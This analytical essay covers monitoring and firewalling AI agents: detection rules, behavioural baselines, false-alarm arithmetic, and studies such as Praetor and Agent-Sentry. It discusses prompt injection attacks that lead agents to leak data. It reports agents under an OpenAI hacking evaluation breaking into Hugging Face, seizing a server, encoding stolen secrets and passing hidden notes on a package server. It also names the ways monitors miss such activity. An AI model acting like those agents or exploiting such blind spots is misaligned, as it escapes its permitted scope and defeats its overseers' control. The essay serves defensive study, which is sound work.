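Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others alone, because decrypting passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it. That seems right, and exempting an agent by name also exempts it when it acts on a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that makes it act against its user's request. The browser add-on and a hijacked agent could run the same decryption command under the same program name. For actions like these, an operator may do better to decide whether agents should take them at all.

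### When every step is allowed

A rule that doesn't fire leaves no entry in an alarm log, so an invented case is easier to follow. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and the agent is allowed to read the accounts mailbox, look up suppliers in a database and email suppliers on an approved list. An invoice from supplier A includes a request for the bank details of all suppliers "for reconciliation", and the agent complies.

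| Tool call | Normal run | Harmful run | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Reads A's invoice | Reads A's invoice, which includes the request | Yes |
| Query database | Looks up A's record | Looks up every supplier's record | Yes, the agent may read the database |
| Send email | Sends A a confirmation | Sends A the bank details of the others | Yes, A is on the approved list |

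No single call breaks a rule, but together the calls disclose private data. The tools also appear in the same order in both runs, so a baseline of tool names would miss the disclosure too.

The company could write a rule for this combination. If the rule raised an alarm whenever a database query came before an outgoing email, it would flag every invoice. Limiting the alarm to queries that return several suppliers' records would be better, but the agent could look the records up one at a time. It could also save them to a file and send the file the next day, after the rule's time window has closed. Each correction covers one more sequence, and the agent may use another without intending to avoid the rule.

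A fixed application flow, whose possible paths a developer writes into a program before it runs, has fewer of these surprises because the developer can review those paths in advance. An agent can combine its tools in any order, and the 604 tools in Toolathlon, the benchmark that Lee analysed, already form 364,212 ordered pairs. Writing rules takes less work than that count suggests, because one broad rule can cover many pairs and most pairs are harmless. But someone still has to recognise the dangerous pairs before an agent uses them, unless the rules are based on where data comes from and where it goes rather than the steps in between.

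### Which threats a fixed rule can capture

Yang argues that more effort can't close this gap completely. In *AgentTrust*, threats fall into two types. A lexical threat contains a recognisable piece of text that harmless actions almost never include, such as a command to delete an entire file system. A pattern can catch it. A semantic threat looks like ordinary work, and what makes it harmful is its destination, content, scope or purpose. Yang illustrates these with pairs of actions:

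- An agent uploads a build file to the company's approved storage service, or uploads stolen secrets to the same service at a location the attacker controls.
- An agent reads a stored secret to repair a failing program, or reads it to steal it.
- An agent installs a genuine software package, or installs a malicious one whose name is nearly the same.

A pattern broad enough to catch the harmful member of such a pair will also catch the harmless one, and a narrower pattern will miss both.

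The argument is strongest for the stored secret, because the two commands can be identical character for character. When they are, no program that reads only the command can tell them apart, not even a language model. It would need other information, such as the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In other pairs, the difference is visible. The two packages have different names, for instance, which a rule could check against a list of approved packages. So what a rule can capture depends partly on which fields it reads, and Yang's proof covers only rules limited to the surface of a single action.

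Yang also assumes that harmless work doesn't contain the text that lexical rules look for. The Sophos data show that this can stop being true. A command line that uses certutil to fetch a program was a good signature when hardly anyone other than attackers wrote one, but coding agents now write them too.

To test the argument, Yang ran the rules on two sets of labelled actions. The first set had 630 actions and covered the same kinds of threat as the rules, which Yang had revised since an earlier version of the system. The second set had 189 new actions, which a second person labelled independently. In the results below, a harmless action counts as a false alarm if it gets any verdict except "allow". A dangerous action counts as missed if the rules allow it, with or without a warning.

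| Test | Correct verdicts | False alarms on harmless actions | Missed dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 familiar kinds of action | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 189 new actions | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| 189 new actions, with extra rules | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |

On the new actions, the rules raised about ten times as many false alarms and missed more than half of the dangerous actions. A good score on familiar cases therefore indicates little about how the rules will perform on actions that somebody else has phrased and combined.

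The last row is Yang's answer to the objection that more rules would solve the problem. Yang wrote an additional set for cloud services, Kubernetes (a system for managing groups of servers) and software build pipelines, using separate development examples, and then tested it on the 189 actions. The share of correct verdicts rose as follows:

| Category | Yang's label | Original rules | With extra rules |
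|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that keep access to a machine | lexical | 73% | 77% |
| File-system configuration | mixed | 50% | 58% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | mixed | 40% | 70% |
| Outgoing network traffic | semantic | 52% | 65% |
| Build and deployment pipelines | semantic | 36% | 48% |
| Software packages | semantic | 50% | 50% |
| System monitoring, with difficult harmless cases | semantic | 59% | 59% |
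| Databases | semantic | 29% | 29% |

Yang emphasises the last three rows, where the extra rules made no difference, and concludes that the limit is structural. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Two other categories labelled "semantic" improved by 12 and 13 points. The stated subject of the new rules didn't include databases, monitoring or software packages, which could explain why those scores didn't change. The categories also average only about 24 actions each, so a single action changes a score by roughly four points. The extra rules were still useful, since they cut missed attacks by more than a third without raising more false alarms.

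The rules still missed one dangerous action in three after an expert had tried to improve them with relevant examples at hand. The three strongest language models that Yang tested correctly judged 84–85% of the same actions, so the task was feasible. Yang deliberately included many attacks that resemble ordinary work and didn't test on live traffic, so the 48.1% doesn't predict how rules would perform for a typical company.

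### Detection in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If unfamiliar sequences defeat detection rules, this incident should be a good example, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of automated actions with no human attacker directing them. Yet monitoring tools raised several alarms, some of them well before the break-in. The following record comes from that disclosure and from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

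| Date in 2026 | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
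| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring linked several signals during the intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reported unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI investigated and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day |

A port sweep is a textbook signature, and the rule for it worked, but the decision that followed was the weak point. An alarm has little effect when the people who receive it expect the behaviour it reports. OpenAI doesn't give the reason for the on-call advice, but a plausible one is that the evaluation asked agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so a port sweep looked like part of the assignment.

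Attribution took longer than detection. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and a week after the activity there ended. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. A server name and an account also appeared in both investigations. These shared traces were enough to link the incidents, so the companies didn't have to recognise the agents' behaviour.

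Most accounts describe the agent's behaviour as familiar. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that once inside, the agent followed "a standard escalation shape". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise says that what is new is the operator's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". The security company Elastic calls the path familiar and says that its existing detection rules watch for such behaviour. However, Elastic sells those rules, and matching them to an attack after the event doesn't show how often they would fire on harmless work.

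Hugging Face's monitoring seems to have had trouble prioritizing signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the later timeline, reports that several security layers produced signals, but that nothing raised their severity or combined them during the attack. This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's July disclosure, which credits the correlation of signals, with help from a language model, for revealing the intrusion. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The agents moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

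The evidence was also hard to read. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, too many to reconstruct by hand. According to noze, the agents had encoded their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. A detection rule that looks for fixed text misses encoded text for the same reason.

One part of the agents' behaviour does fit the idea of an unforeseen combination. From May, agents in OpenAI's research environment left notes for one another on a server meant for distributing software packages. At first they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server. As with the invoice agent, each action was permitted, but the agents combined them to use the server in a new way. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still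 didn't know how significant it was.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that a monitor it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim rests on the company's own retrospective test on a known incident, which doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. False alarms matter more under OpenAI's new procedure, because staff are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. Harmless work will therefore be interrupted whenever they can't establish this in time.

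## Why is a baseline of normal behaviour hard to build for an agent?

Unlike a detection rule, a baseline can catch a harmful combination of actions that nobody foresaw. The baselines for print and mail programs consisted of call sequences, the kind of baseline that an agent's varied work disrupts most. An operator can also record how much an agent does, or which tools and data it uses. These records don't depend on the order of the agent's calls, but they have other problems.

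### Volumes, sets and sequences

A volume baseline tracks quantities, such as calls per hour or database records read per run, and raises an alarm when a new value is far from the usual ones. The common measure of this distance is the z-score, (x − m)/s, where x is the new value, m is the past average and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much past values varied. If an agent reads 200 records an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 50, an hour with 500 records has a z-score of 6. A set baseline stores the tools, files or destinations that the agent has used and raises an alarm when the agent uses a new one. A sequence baseline stores the order of calls, as stide does.

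The invented invoice agent from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. Supplier A's invoice tricked the agent into looking up every supplier's bank details and emailing them to A. Suppose the company has 400 suppliers.

| What the baseline records | Normal run | Harmful run | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: supplier records read per invoice | 1 | 400 | Yes |
| Set: tools and email recipients used before | Mail, database, email; supplier A | The same | No |
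| Sequence: order of tools | Read, query, send | The same | No |

Only the volume baseline catches the theft, and it would miss an agent that took one extra record with each invoice. A more detailed set that stored pairs of invoice sender and supplier record could catch this, because the pair "A's invoice, B's record" would be new. But it would also raise a false alarm at the first pair for every new supplier.

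A new order of calls doesn't affect baselines built on volumes or sets, but other kinds of variety do. In Mehta's programming tests, one model's runs were about eight times as long as another's, so a baseline for calls per run would be useless after a change of model. Sets work well when they are small and closed. An agent with eight tools may use all of them within days, and a call to a ninth would then justify an alarm. But a research agent opens new web pages in almost every run. The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass works for files and destinations as well as for sequences, so an operator can check whether a set has stopped growing before relying on it.

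### New and short-lived agents

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent to establish a baseline. The suggested measures include how often the agent uses each tool, how often it hands a case to a person and how many tasks it completes. Most of the measures are volumes or rates, and none requires storing the order of the agent's actions.

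The number of runs matters more than the number of weeks. By the formula from Fournier and colleagues, an operator needs 299 runs to be 95% sure of having seen a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. An agent that runs 20 times a day completes 280 runs in two weeks, just short of that number. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs, the same agent would need about 150 days.

Some agents don't exist long enough for a security team to build a baseline. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, cites a software company's security chief who described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. Such an agent has no history to compare with, and its activity may not even be recorded under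 the right agent.

An operator could give a new agent the pooled history of similar agents, but how well that works depends on how similar they are. The same print program had largely different baselines at MIT and the University of New Mexico, and two agents with the same model and tools may differ more than that if their users ask for different things.

### History that goes out of date

An agent's behaviour changes when somebody replaces its model, rewrites its instructions or adds a tool. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It recommends rolling windows, in which new data gradually replace old, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones.

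A short window keeps the baseline current but leaves out older runs. With 20 runs a day, a one-week window contains 140 runs. A harmless behaviour that occurs in one run in 50 has about a 6% chance of not appearing in it, and one that occurs in one run in 200 has about a 50% chance. Rare but legitimate jobs, such as closing the accounts at the end of a quarter, look new every time.

AWS also suggests comparing anomalies with the dates of configuration and model changes. That helps when alarms double the day after an update, but not when users start asking for different work, since nobody logs that as a deployment. Staff may also blame the update for an intrusion that began on the same day.

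Alarm thresholds can go out of date even while a detector still separates good from bad. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a classifier for malicious programs, not a behavioural baseline. The classifier was trained on three months of data, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next eleven months it still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but in two of those months the threshold flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files.

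### One agent with many users

Suppose 100 people use the same agent. Ninety-nine of them read five customer records a day through it, and one, who prepares reports, reads 500. The average is about 10 records and the standard deviation about 49, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at roughly 158 records. The report writer would trigger it every working day, while an intruder using one of the 99 ordinary accounts could read 150 records a day, 30 times that person's usual number, without triggering it.

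Separate baselines for each user would solve both problems, but each would contain only a fraction of the agent's history, and some would contain hardly any. Pogorelec quotes an example of a healthcare organisation where an authorised user might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. The user's return looks suspicious even though it is part of the job.

A baseline of the user's own activity is no substitute either, because an agent may open a system that the user never uses directly. To judge such an action, a security team may need to know what the user asked for, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the task. A log that records only the agent's name and the tool it called lacks this information.

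### Harmful activity in the record

A clean record of normal behaviour is harder to guarantee for an agent than for the MIT print service, where Hofmeyr and colleagues could at least rule out the one attack they knew of. For example, a baseline recorded in OpenAI's research environment in June 2026 would have included the agents' notes to one another as ordinary use of the package server.

Rolling updates can also hide a large change in behaviour if it happens slowly, because the baseline moves with it. Suppose an operator updates a baseline for how much data an agent reads every week, and sets the alarm at 50% above the previous week's level. An agent whose reading grows by just under 50% a week never triggers the alarm, yet after ten weeks it reads more than 50 times as much as at the start. The growth may come from a patient attacker or from an agent gaining users. Keeping an old, fixed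 baseline alongside the rolling one would reveal the change, but it would also flag the legitimate growth that rolling updates were meant to accommodate.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a baseline with none of these faults would raise mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose an agent service has 10,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, and its baseline flags every harmful run and only 2% of harmless ones. The baseline would raise about 200 false alarms a day and one true alarm. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, would be just under 0.5%.

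Precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is bd/(bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, or the share of all runs that are harmful; d is the share of harmful runs that the baseline flags; and f is the false-positive rate. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) used this reasoning to argue that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. Similarly, if a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. This surprised Axelsson too, because people tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition.

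| False-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Precision if the baseline catches the one harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

Catching more of the harmful runs hardly changes precision, because there is only one a day. If the baseline detected that run only half the time, precision in the first row would fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. Reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% raises precision eighteenfold.

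A 1% false-alarm rate meant only two false alarms a day for the MIT print service, compared with 100 for the 10,000 daily agent runs here. A sequence baseline for an agent could raise many more. If 1% of windows are new, then by the earlier estimate 6–33% of 45-call runs contain at least one, which would mean 600 to 3,300 alarms a day.

Some false alarms can be investigated together. If an updated tool causes 150 of them, one investigation may explain them all, and an operator can add an exception. But each exception also suppresses the alarm for any harmful run that looks the same.

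A more basic objection is that a baseline helps detect unusual activity, which is not the same as harmful activity. Sommer and Paxson made this point in 2010 in *Outside the Closed World*, and argued that somebody must still work out what the detected anomalies mean. An agent that struggles with a hard question may act in an unfamiliar order even when there is no attack. The harmful invoice run, however, looked normal by two of the three baselines.

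### A simulated comparison of detectors

Canale compared several kinds of detector on the same events in a simulation of a large company's systems, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation contains 200 people, their devices and the company's software services, which produce 415,040 events a day in 35 logs. The study is not about AI agents. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as misuse of emergency access or bulk copying of data, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers responding to a fault. Each run covered 36 hours, and the detectors learned normal behaviour during the first 12. The main results are averages over ten versions of the company.

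People have limited time to read alarms, so Canale compared the detectors by ranking each one's alarms from most to least suspicious and measuring recall, the share of attacks found, up to the point where false positives exceeded ten a day.

| Detector | False positives a day at its own setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
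| Behaviour baselines (volumes and sets) | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| N-gram sequences | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Fused signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned signals, fused across linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The first three detectors found more than half of the attacks, but raised so many false alarms that the real attacks were hard to pick out. The sequence detector raised by far the most false alarms, but it also found 81% of the attacks that misused people's accounts, more than any other detector. It was almost the only one to catch some types of attack, including one account appearing in two distant cities within an hour. It doesn't record time or distance, so it must have reacted to an unusual sequence of events.

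Fusion reduces the noise by combining signals about the same person or machine. Each signal of strength s gets a weight w = s/(1 + f/10), where f is the number of times a day that its rule fires. The signal then raises the existing risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). For example, a signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.53 if its rule fires five times a day. Two different signals with this weight raise the risk from 0 to 0.78, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. If the rule fires 300 times a day, the weight is only 0.026, and it would take nearly 50 such signals to reach the threshold, even without the gradual decay that Canale applies to the risk.

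Under this formula, if a large share of an agent's harmless runs contain a new sequence, the rule for new sequences fires constantly and fusion gives it almost no weight. Canale found this problem with a set baseline for programs that had never run in the company before. When employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, fusion's recall on attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%.

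Every detector that kept false positives manageable missed three types of attack that moved or read unusually large amounts of data. After noticing this, Canale added volume baselines for each account, table and hour of the day, and for each data transfer between sites. These caught 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false positives. Versions that ignored the hour flagged the nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 unusual transfers between sites. Finer baselines worked better, but they need more history, and a new agent has little.

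The absolute numbers shouldn't be applied to an agent service, because twelve hours is a very short time to learn normal behaviour and the sequence detector mixed all of a person's activity in one stream, which makes the order more random. Even with 30 days of learning on a separate synthetic dataset of about 1,000 employees, the baselines still produced 291 false positives a day and the sequence detector about 12,400.

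The results for tuned detectors are probably too favourable. Tuning here means suppressing, for each account, the rules that fire on harmless activity. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after this tuning, and the best detector's recall was 30% on those, compared with 97% on the earlier types. The simulated company also has about 35 attacks a day. If the best detector produced the same 19 false positives a day in a company with one daily attack, there would be about 27 false positives for every attack it found.

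### When a quiet baseline finds nothing

An operator who receives too many alarms can raise the threshold, add exceptions or give common signals less weight, but any of these can loosen the baseline until it detects nothing. Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks staged by the laboratory's testers. Users there normally log in to machines they haven't used before, and the behaviour baselines raised 32,000 false alarms a day while finding 37% of the 169 staged attacks. Rarity-weighted fusion, which gives common signals less weight, reduced the false alarms to three a day but found none of the attacks.

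On a dashboard, that would look like a great improvement. The failure could be noticed only by having known attacks in the data, and the same applies to an agent. Before trusting a baseline that raises few alarms, an operator can replay harmful runs, such as the invoice theft, and check that they still raise an alarm after each adjustment. Like detection rules, this test covers only the attacks somebody thought of.

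### What organisations report

Security staff disagree widely about whether they can build such baselines. In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey of 525 security professionals in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Pogorelec, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at building and maintaining baselines for AI agents, about two in five said they were very or extremely effective, and few chose anything in between. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user logins.

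The trade publication IT Brew also reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation. That figure covers all users and systems, not just agents, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the poor ratings. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack an inventory of their agents and that existing tools focus mostly on human behaviour. Her explanation is plausible, but her employer benefits if customers think they need new tools. The survey records only opinions, and respondents who called their baselines extremely effective may have received few alarms.

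One large deployment suggests that baselines for agents can at least produce few alerts. In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how Salesforce looks for abuse of agents that its customers build. An unsigned wiki summary of the transcript, ai-era's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, reports about 1.8 million prompts and fewer than 30 alerts a day from more than 12,000 active agents. The summary deserves some caution, since it leaves one speaker's surname uncertain. Its figures work out to about 150 prompts per agent a day, so the average agent builds up a history quickly.

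By this account, Salesforce compares each session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It measures how many database calls a session makes, how much of the available data it reads and whether it touches fields that agents seldom use, but it ignores the order of the calls. The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, but stopped because agents write the queries themselves, so complexity reflected an agent's design more than anyone's intent. New agents cause extra alarms for about 14 days, which is consistent with AWS's advice to collect at least two weeks of data.

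ai-era also reports that baselines for each agent within an organisation caused far fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, because an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that agents are always too varied for a baseline. However, 30 alarms a day is partly a choice of threshold, and the summary gives neither the share of alarms that were true nor the number of attacks missed. Salesforce staff were still scoring past alarms for accuracy at the time of the talk. The system also worked in batches, so an alarm could come 12 to 24 hours after the session that caused it.

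## Can learned sequences still protect agents that do a narrow set of tasks?

Salesforce's baselines ignore the order of an agent's calls, but an agent with a single job may work in a regular enough order for monitoring to use it. A customer-service agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and emails the customer rarely has a reason to change the order. If the growth curve for its traces flattens early, as it did for the MIT print jobs, an unrecorded sequence is rare in harmless work. An operator could then block a call that produces one, rather than only raise an alarm.

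*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) supports the idea that agents' traces have a simple structure. The paper records which action directly follows which, and so reduces the traces to finite automata, which are sets of states with permitted moves between them. When used as a memory of past workflows, these automata outperformed an earlier method on all eight datasets. They could also predict an agent's next step and whether a run would fail.

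However, an automaton can be compact because it permits too much. If an agent sometimes makes two database queries in a row, an automaton that remembers only the latest action permits any number in a row. This barely affects predictions of the next step but seriously weakens protection against data theft.

### A firewall compiled from harmless traces

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, uses a longer memory and adds limits on arguments. The result is a firewall called Praetor, which checks each tool call before it runs. An operator first collects traces known to be harmless, and the software then compiles them:

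1. Treat each call as a state, made up of the tool's name and the names of up to three tools called just before it. Sending an email after writing a summary is therefore a different state from sending one straight after reading the ticket.
2. Record every move from one state to the next, with the arguments of the new call.
3. Set limits on the arguments for each move. A number must fall within the recorded range, widened by 5% at either end, so recorded amounts of 20 to 400 give a limit of 19 to 420. A value from a fixed list must match a recorded one. Text must be close in meaning to recorded text.
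4. Remove states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, since so few examples give unreliable limits. (Taken literally, this would also remove the last call of a workflow, which has no onward moves, so the software presumably makes an exception.)

An embedding model turns each text into 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The firewall stores the average of the recorded texts' numbers and the maximum distance of any recorded text from that average. It accepts a new text if its distance from the average is at most that maximum plus 0.05.

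While the agent works, the firewall tracks the current state. If the next call is a permitted move and its arguments are within the limits, the firewall allows it. Otherwise, the firewall blocks the call, returns an error and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else. Suppose a malicious ticket tells the customer-service agent to email an attacker immediately. Harmless runs always include a summary first, so there is no permitted move from reading to sending, and the firewall blocks the email.

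Each permitted move covers five consecutive calls: the new one, the current one and the three before it. The firewall checks order the same way stide does with windows of five tool names, except that the firewall acts on the first mismatch. An operator can also compile an automaton from a written policy, as in *Sapien* (2026), but Dang's method needs only traces.

### Results in structured workflows

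Dang took attacks from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on simulated agents, and harmless traces from ToolBench. Three of the five scenarios had structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. For comparison, Dang also tested a scanner that has no memory of earlier calls in a run, although it does track how often events occur over seven days. These are the average attack success rates in the three workflows:

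| Type of attack | No defence | Scanner | Dang's firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Indirect injection (through material the agent reads) | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Multi-step theft of data | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| All types | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% |

Two thirds of the firewall's advantage over the scanner comes from multi-step theft, in which each call may look ordinary but the sequence is unusual. The two did equally well against direct injection. Running the scanner behind the firewall reduced overall attack success to 0.8%.

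Part of the result has little to do with sequences. In customer service, 42% of the multi-step thefts ended in a call to a tool that never appeared in the harmless traces, so a list of allowed tools alone would have stopped them. The share was 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system automation. The attacks and harmless traces also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart than they would be for a single deployed agent.

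A memory of three earlier calls worked best among the settings Dang tried. In a separate test, 200 attacks took three normal steps before the harmful one. All of them succeeded with a memory of one call, 45% with two, and none with three. A memory of four calls raised the failure rate for harmless tasks to 3.2%, and five calls raised it to 7.1%, because longer sequences recur less often.

The best length may depend partly on the attacks in the test, as it did for stide. A monitor that checks only five calls at a time would miss an attack that looks normal over five calls but not over seven. However, the success rate across all five types of attack also fell from 15% to 8.5% to 2.2% as the memory grew to three, and hardly changed after that.

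### The cost to harmless work

Dang held back 100 harmless traces from the 500 and ran them through the firewall, and two of the tasks failed because the firewall blocked a call. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. About two thirds of the blocked calls belonged to rare but legitimate sequences, and the rest had arguments slightly outside the limits. When Dang increased the collection to 5,000 traces, failures fell to 0.2%, as expected if this agent's growth curve flattens.

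With blocking, the base-rate problem from the previous section leads to failed requests instead of alarms to investigate. If 2% of harmless runs fail, a service with 10,000 such runs a day leaves 200 users without what they asked for.

The agent's action sequences also have to stay regular over time. After Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24.0% of harmless tasks failed. Adding 350 new sequences that people had approved reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates the labour at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which is little time to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is safe.

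The firewall also treats whatever is in its training traces as safe, so Dang recommends recording the traces with invented requests in an isolated environment, where no attacker can influence them. As with the Unix programs, such a baseline misses some of what real users do. Dang reports that attackers can get past the text limits by rewording arguments, so sensitive arguments need exact matching.

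The firewall could also miss a smaller version of the invented invoice theft. It would probably stop the agent from looking up 400 suppliers in a row, because a normal run makes only one query. But if supplier A's invoice asks only for supplier B's bank details, the order of calls is normal, and B's name is a familiar value because B sends invoices too. Each limit applies to a single argument, so none checks whether the record belongs to the supplier who sent the invoice. Only the limit on the email's text might reveal the theft.

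### Less structured work

Dang's other two scenarios, a travel planner and a research agent, involved more open-ended tasks. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against the travel planner and 12.6% of the time against the research agent, which brings the average over all five scenarios to 5.6%. That average isn't comparable with the scanner's 12.8%, which covers only the structured workflows.

According to Dang, varied harmless work makes the automaton more permissive. The automaton for the customer service agent, which had 15 tools, permitted 620 moves, while the one for the research agent, which had 64 tools, permitted 1,650. An attack on the research agent therefore had more permitted routes to a harmful call. The limits on arguments probably widen too, because a refund agent's messages resemble one another, while a research agent may search for almost anything. Indirect injection succeeded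 in 18.2% of attempts against the research agent and 2.6% against the customer service agent.

Dang's 2.0% failure rate on harmless tasks comes from customer-service traces. The rate should be higher for an agent with more varied work, because 500 traces would miss more of its legitimate sequences. A permissive automaton can therefore let more attacks through and still block more harmless tasks.

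### Adding where values came from

Whether a payment is legitimate often depends on who supplied the account number, and the order of calls doesn't reveal that. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, therefore add provenance, the record of where each value came from. The agent must state whether each argument comes from the user's request or from an earlier tool call. The system treats some tools as untrusted because outsiders can write what they return, for example emails. It then checks each action with lasting effects, such as a payment, in up to three layers:

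1. **Structure and provenance.** A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the number of earlier lookups and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The system allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards, and passes anything in between to the next layer.
2. **Allowed values.** The system allows the action if its sensitive values, such as account numbers, occurred in past harmless runs and come from a trusted source this time.
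3. **Model judge.** A language model compares the remaining actions with the user's request and allows or blocks them.

Suppose a user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains a new account number. The first layer gives an uncertain result because the number comes from an untrusted source, and the second finds no match for it. The judge can identify the payment as one the user requested.

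Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 hand-written checks. It needs less data but sends 31% of decisions to the judge, compared with 3.1% for the classifier. Both versions learn from recorded attacks as well as harmless runs, whereas Dang's firewall learns only from harmless runs.

The agent reports its own sources, so a hijacked agent could give false ones. The system compares some of these claims with the text the tools returned. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this check reduces the problem but does not remove it.

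They tested seven simulated agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping. The original tasks, from the public benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn, yielded only 126 harmless runs. The researchers therefore had a language model generate 757 more tasks, which they reworded in thousands of ways to obtain 3,299 harmless runs.

| Source of training runs | Test runs | First layer | Injections blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
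|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | The same runs | Checks | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Original tasks | Other runs from this set | Checks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Original tasks, plus some generated ones | Other runs of original tasks | Classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | Checks | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | Classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
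| Generated tasks | Original tasks | Checks | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Generated tasks | Original tasks | Classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The paper's abstract leads with the results in the first row, where the system blocked 94.3% of injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. That test used the same runs the system had learned from. Sequeira and colleagues chose this setup to match rival defences whose policies cover the whole benchmark. The other rows are a better guide for an operator, because new runs won't be in the log the system learned from.

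The last two rows matter most for an agent whose users change their habits. The agents and tools were the same as in training, but the requests were worded in a different style. In most of the generated tasks, users state at least one sensitive detail themselves, such as the account number. In the original tasks, they say something like "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", so every detail comes from a file. That looks like an injection to a system trained on the generated tasks. Some of the original tasks also involved new tool sequences. With the classifier, the system allowed only five of the shopping agent's 11 harmless runs.

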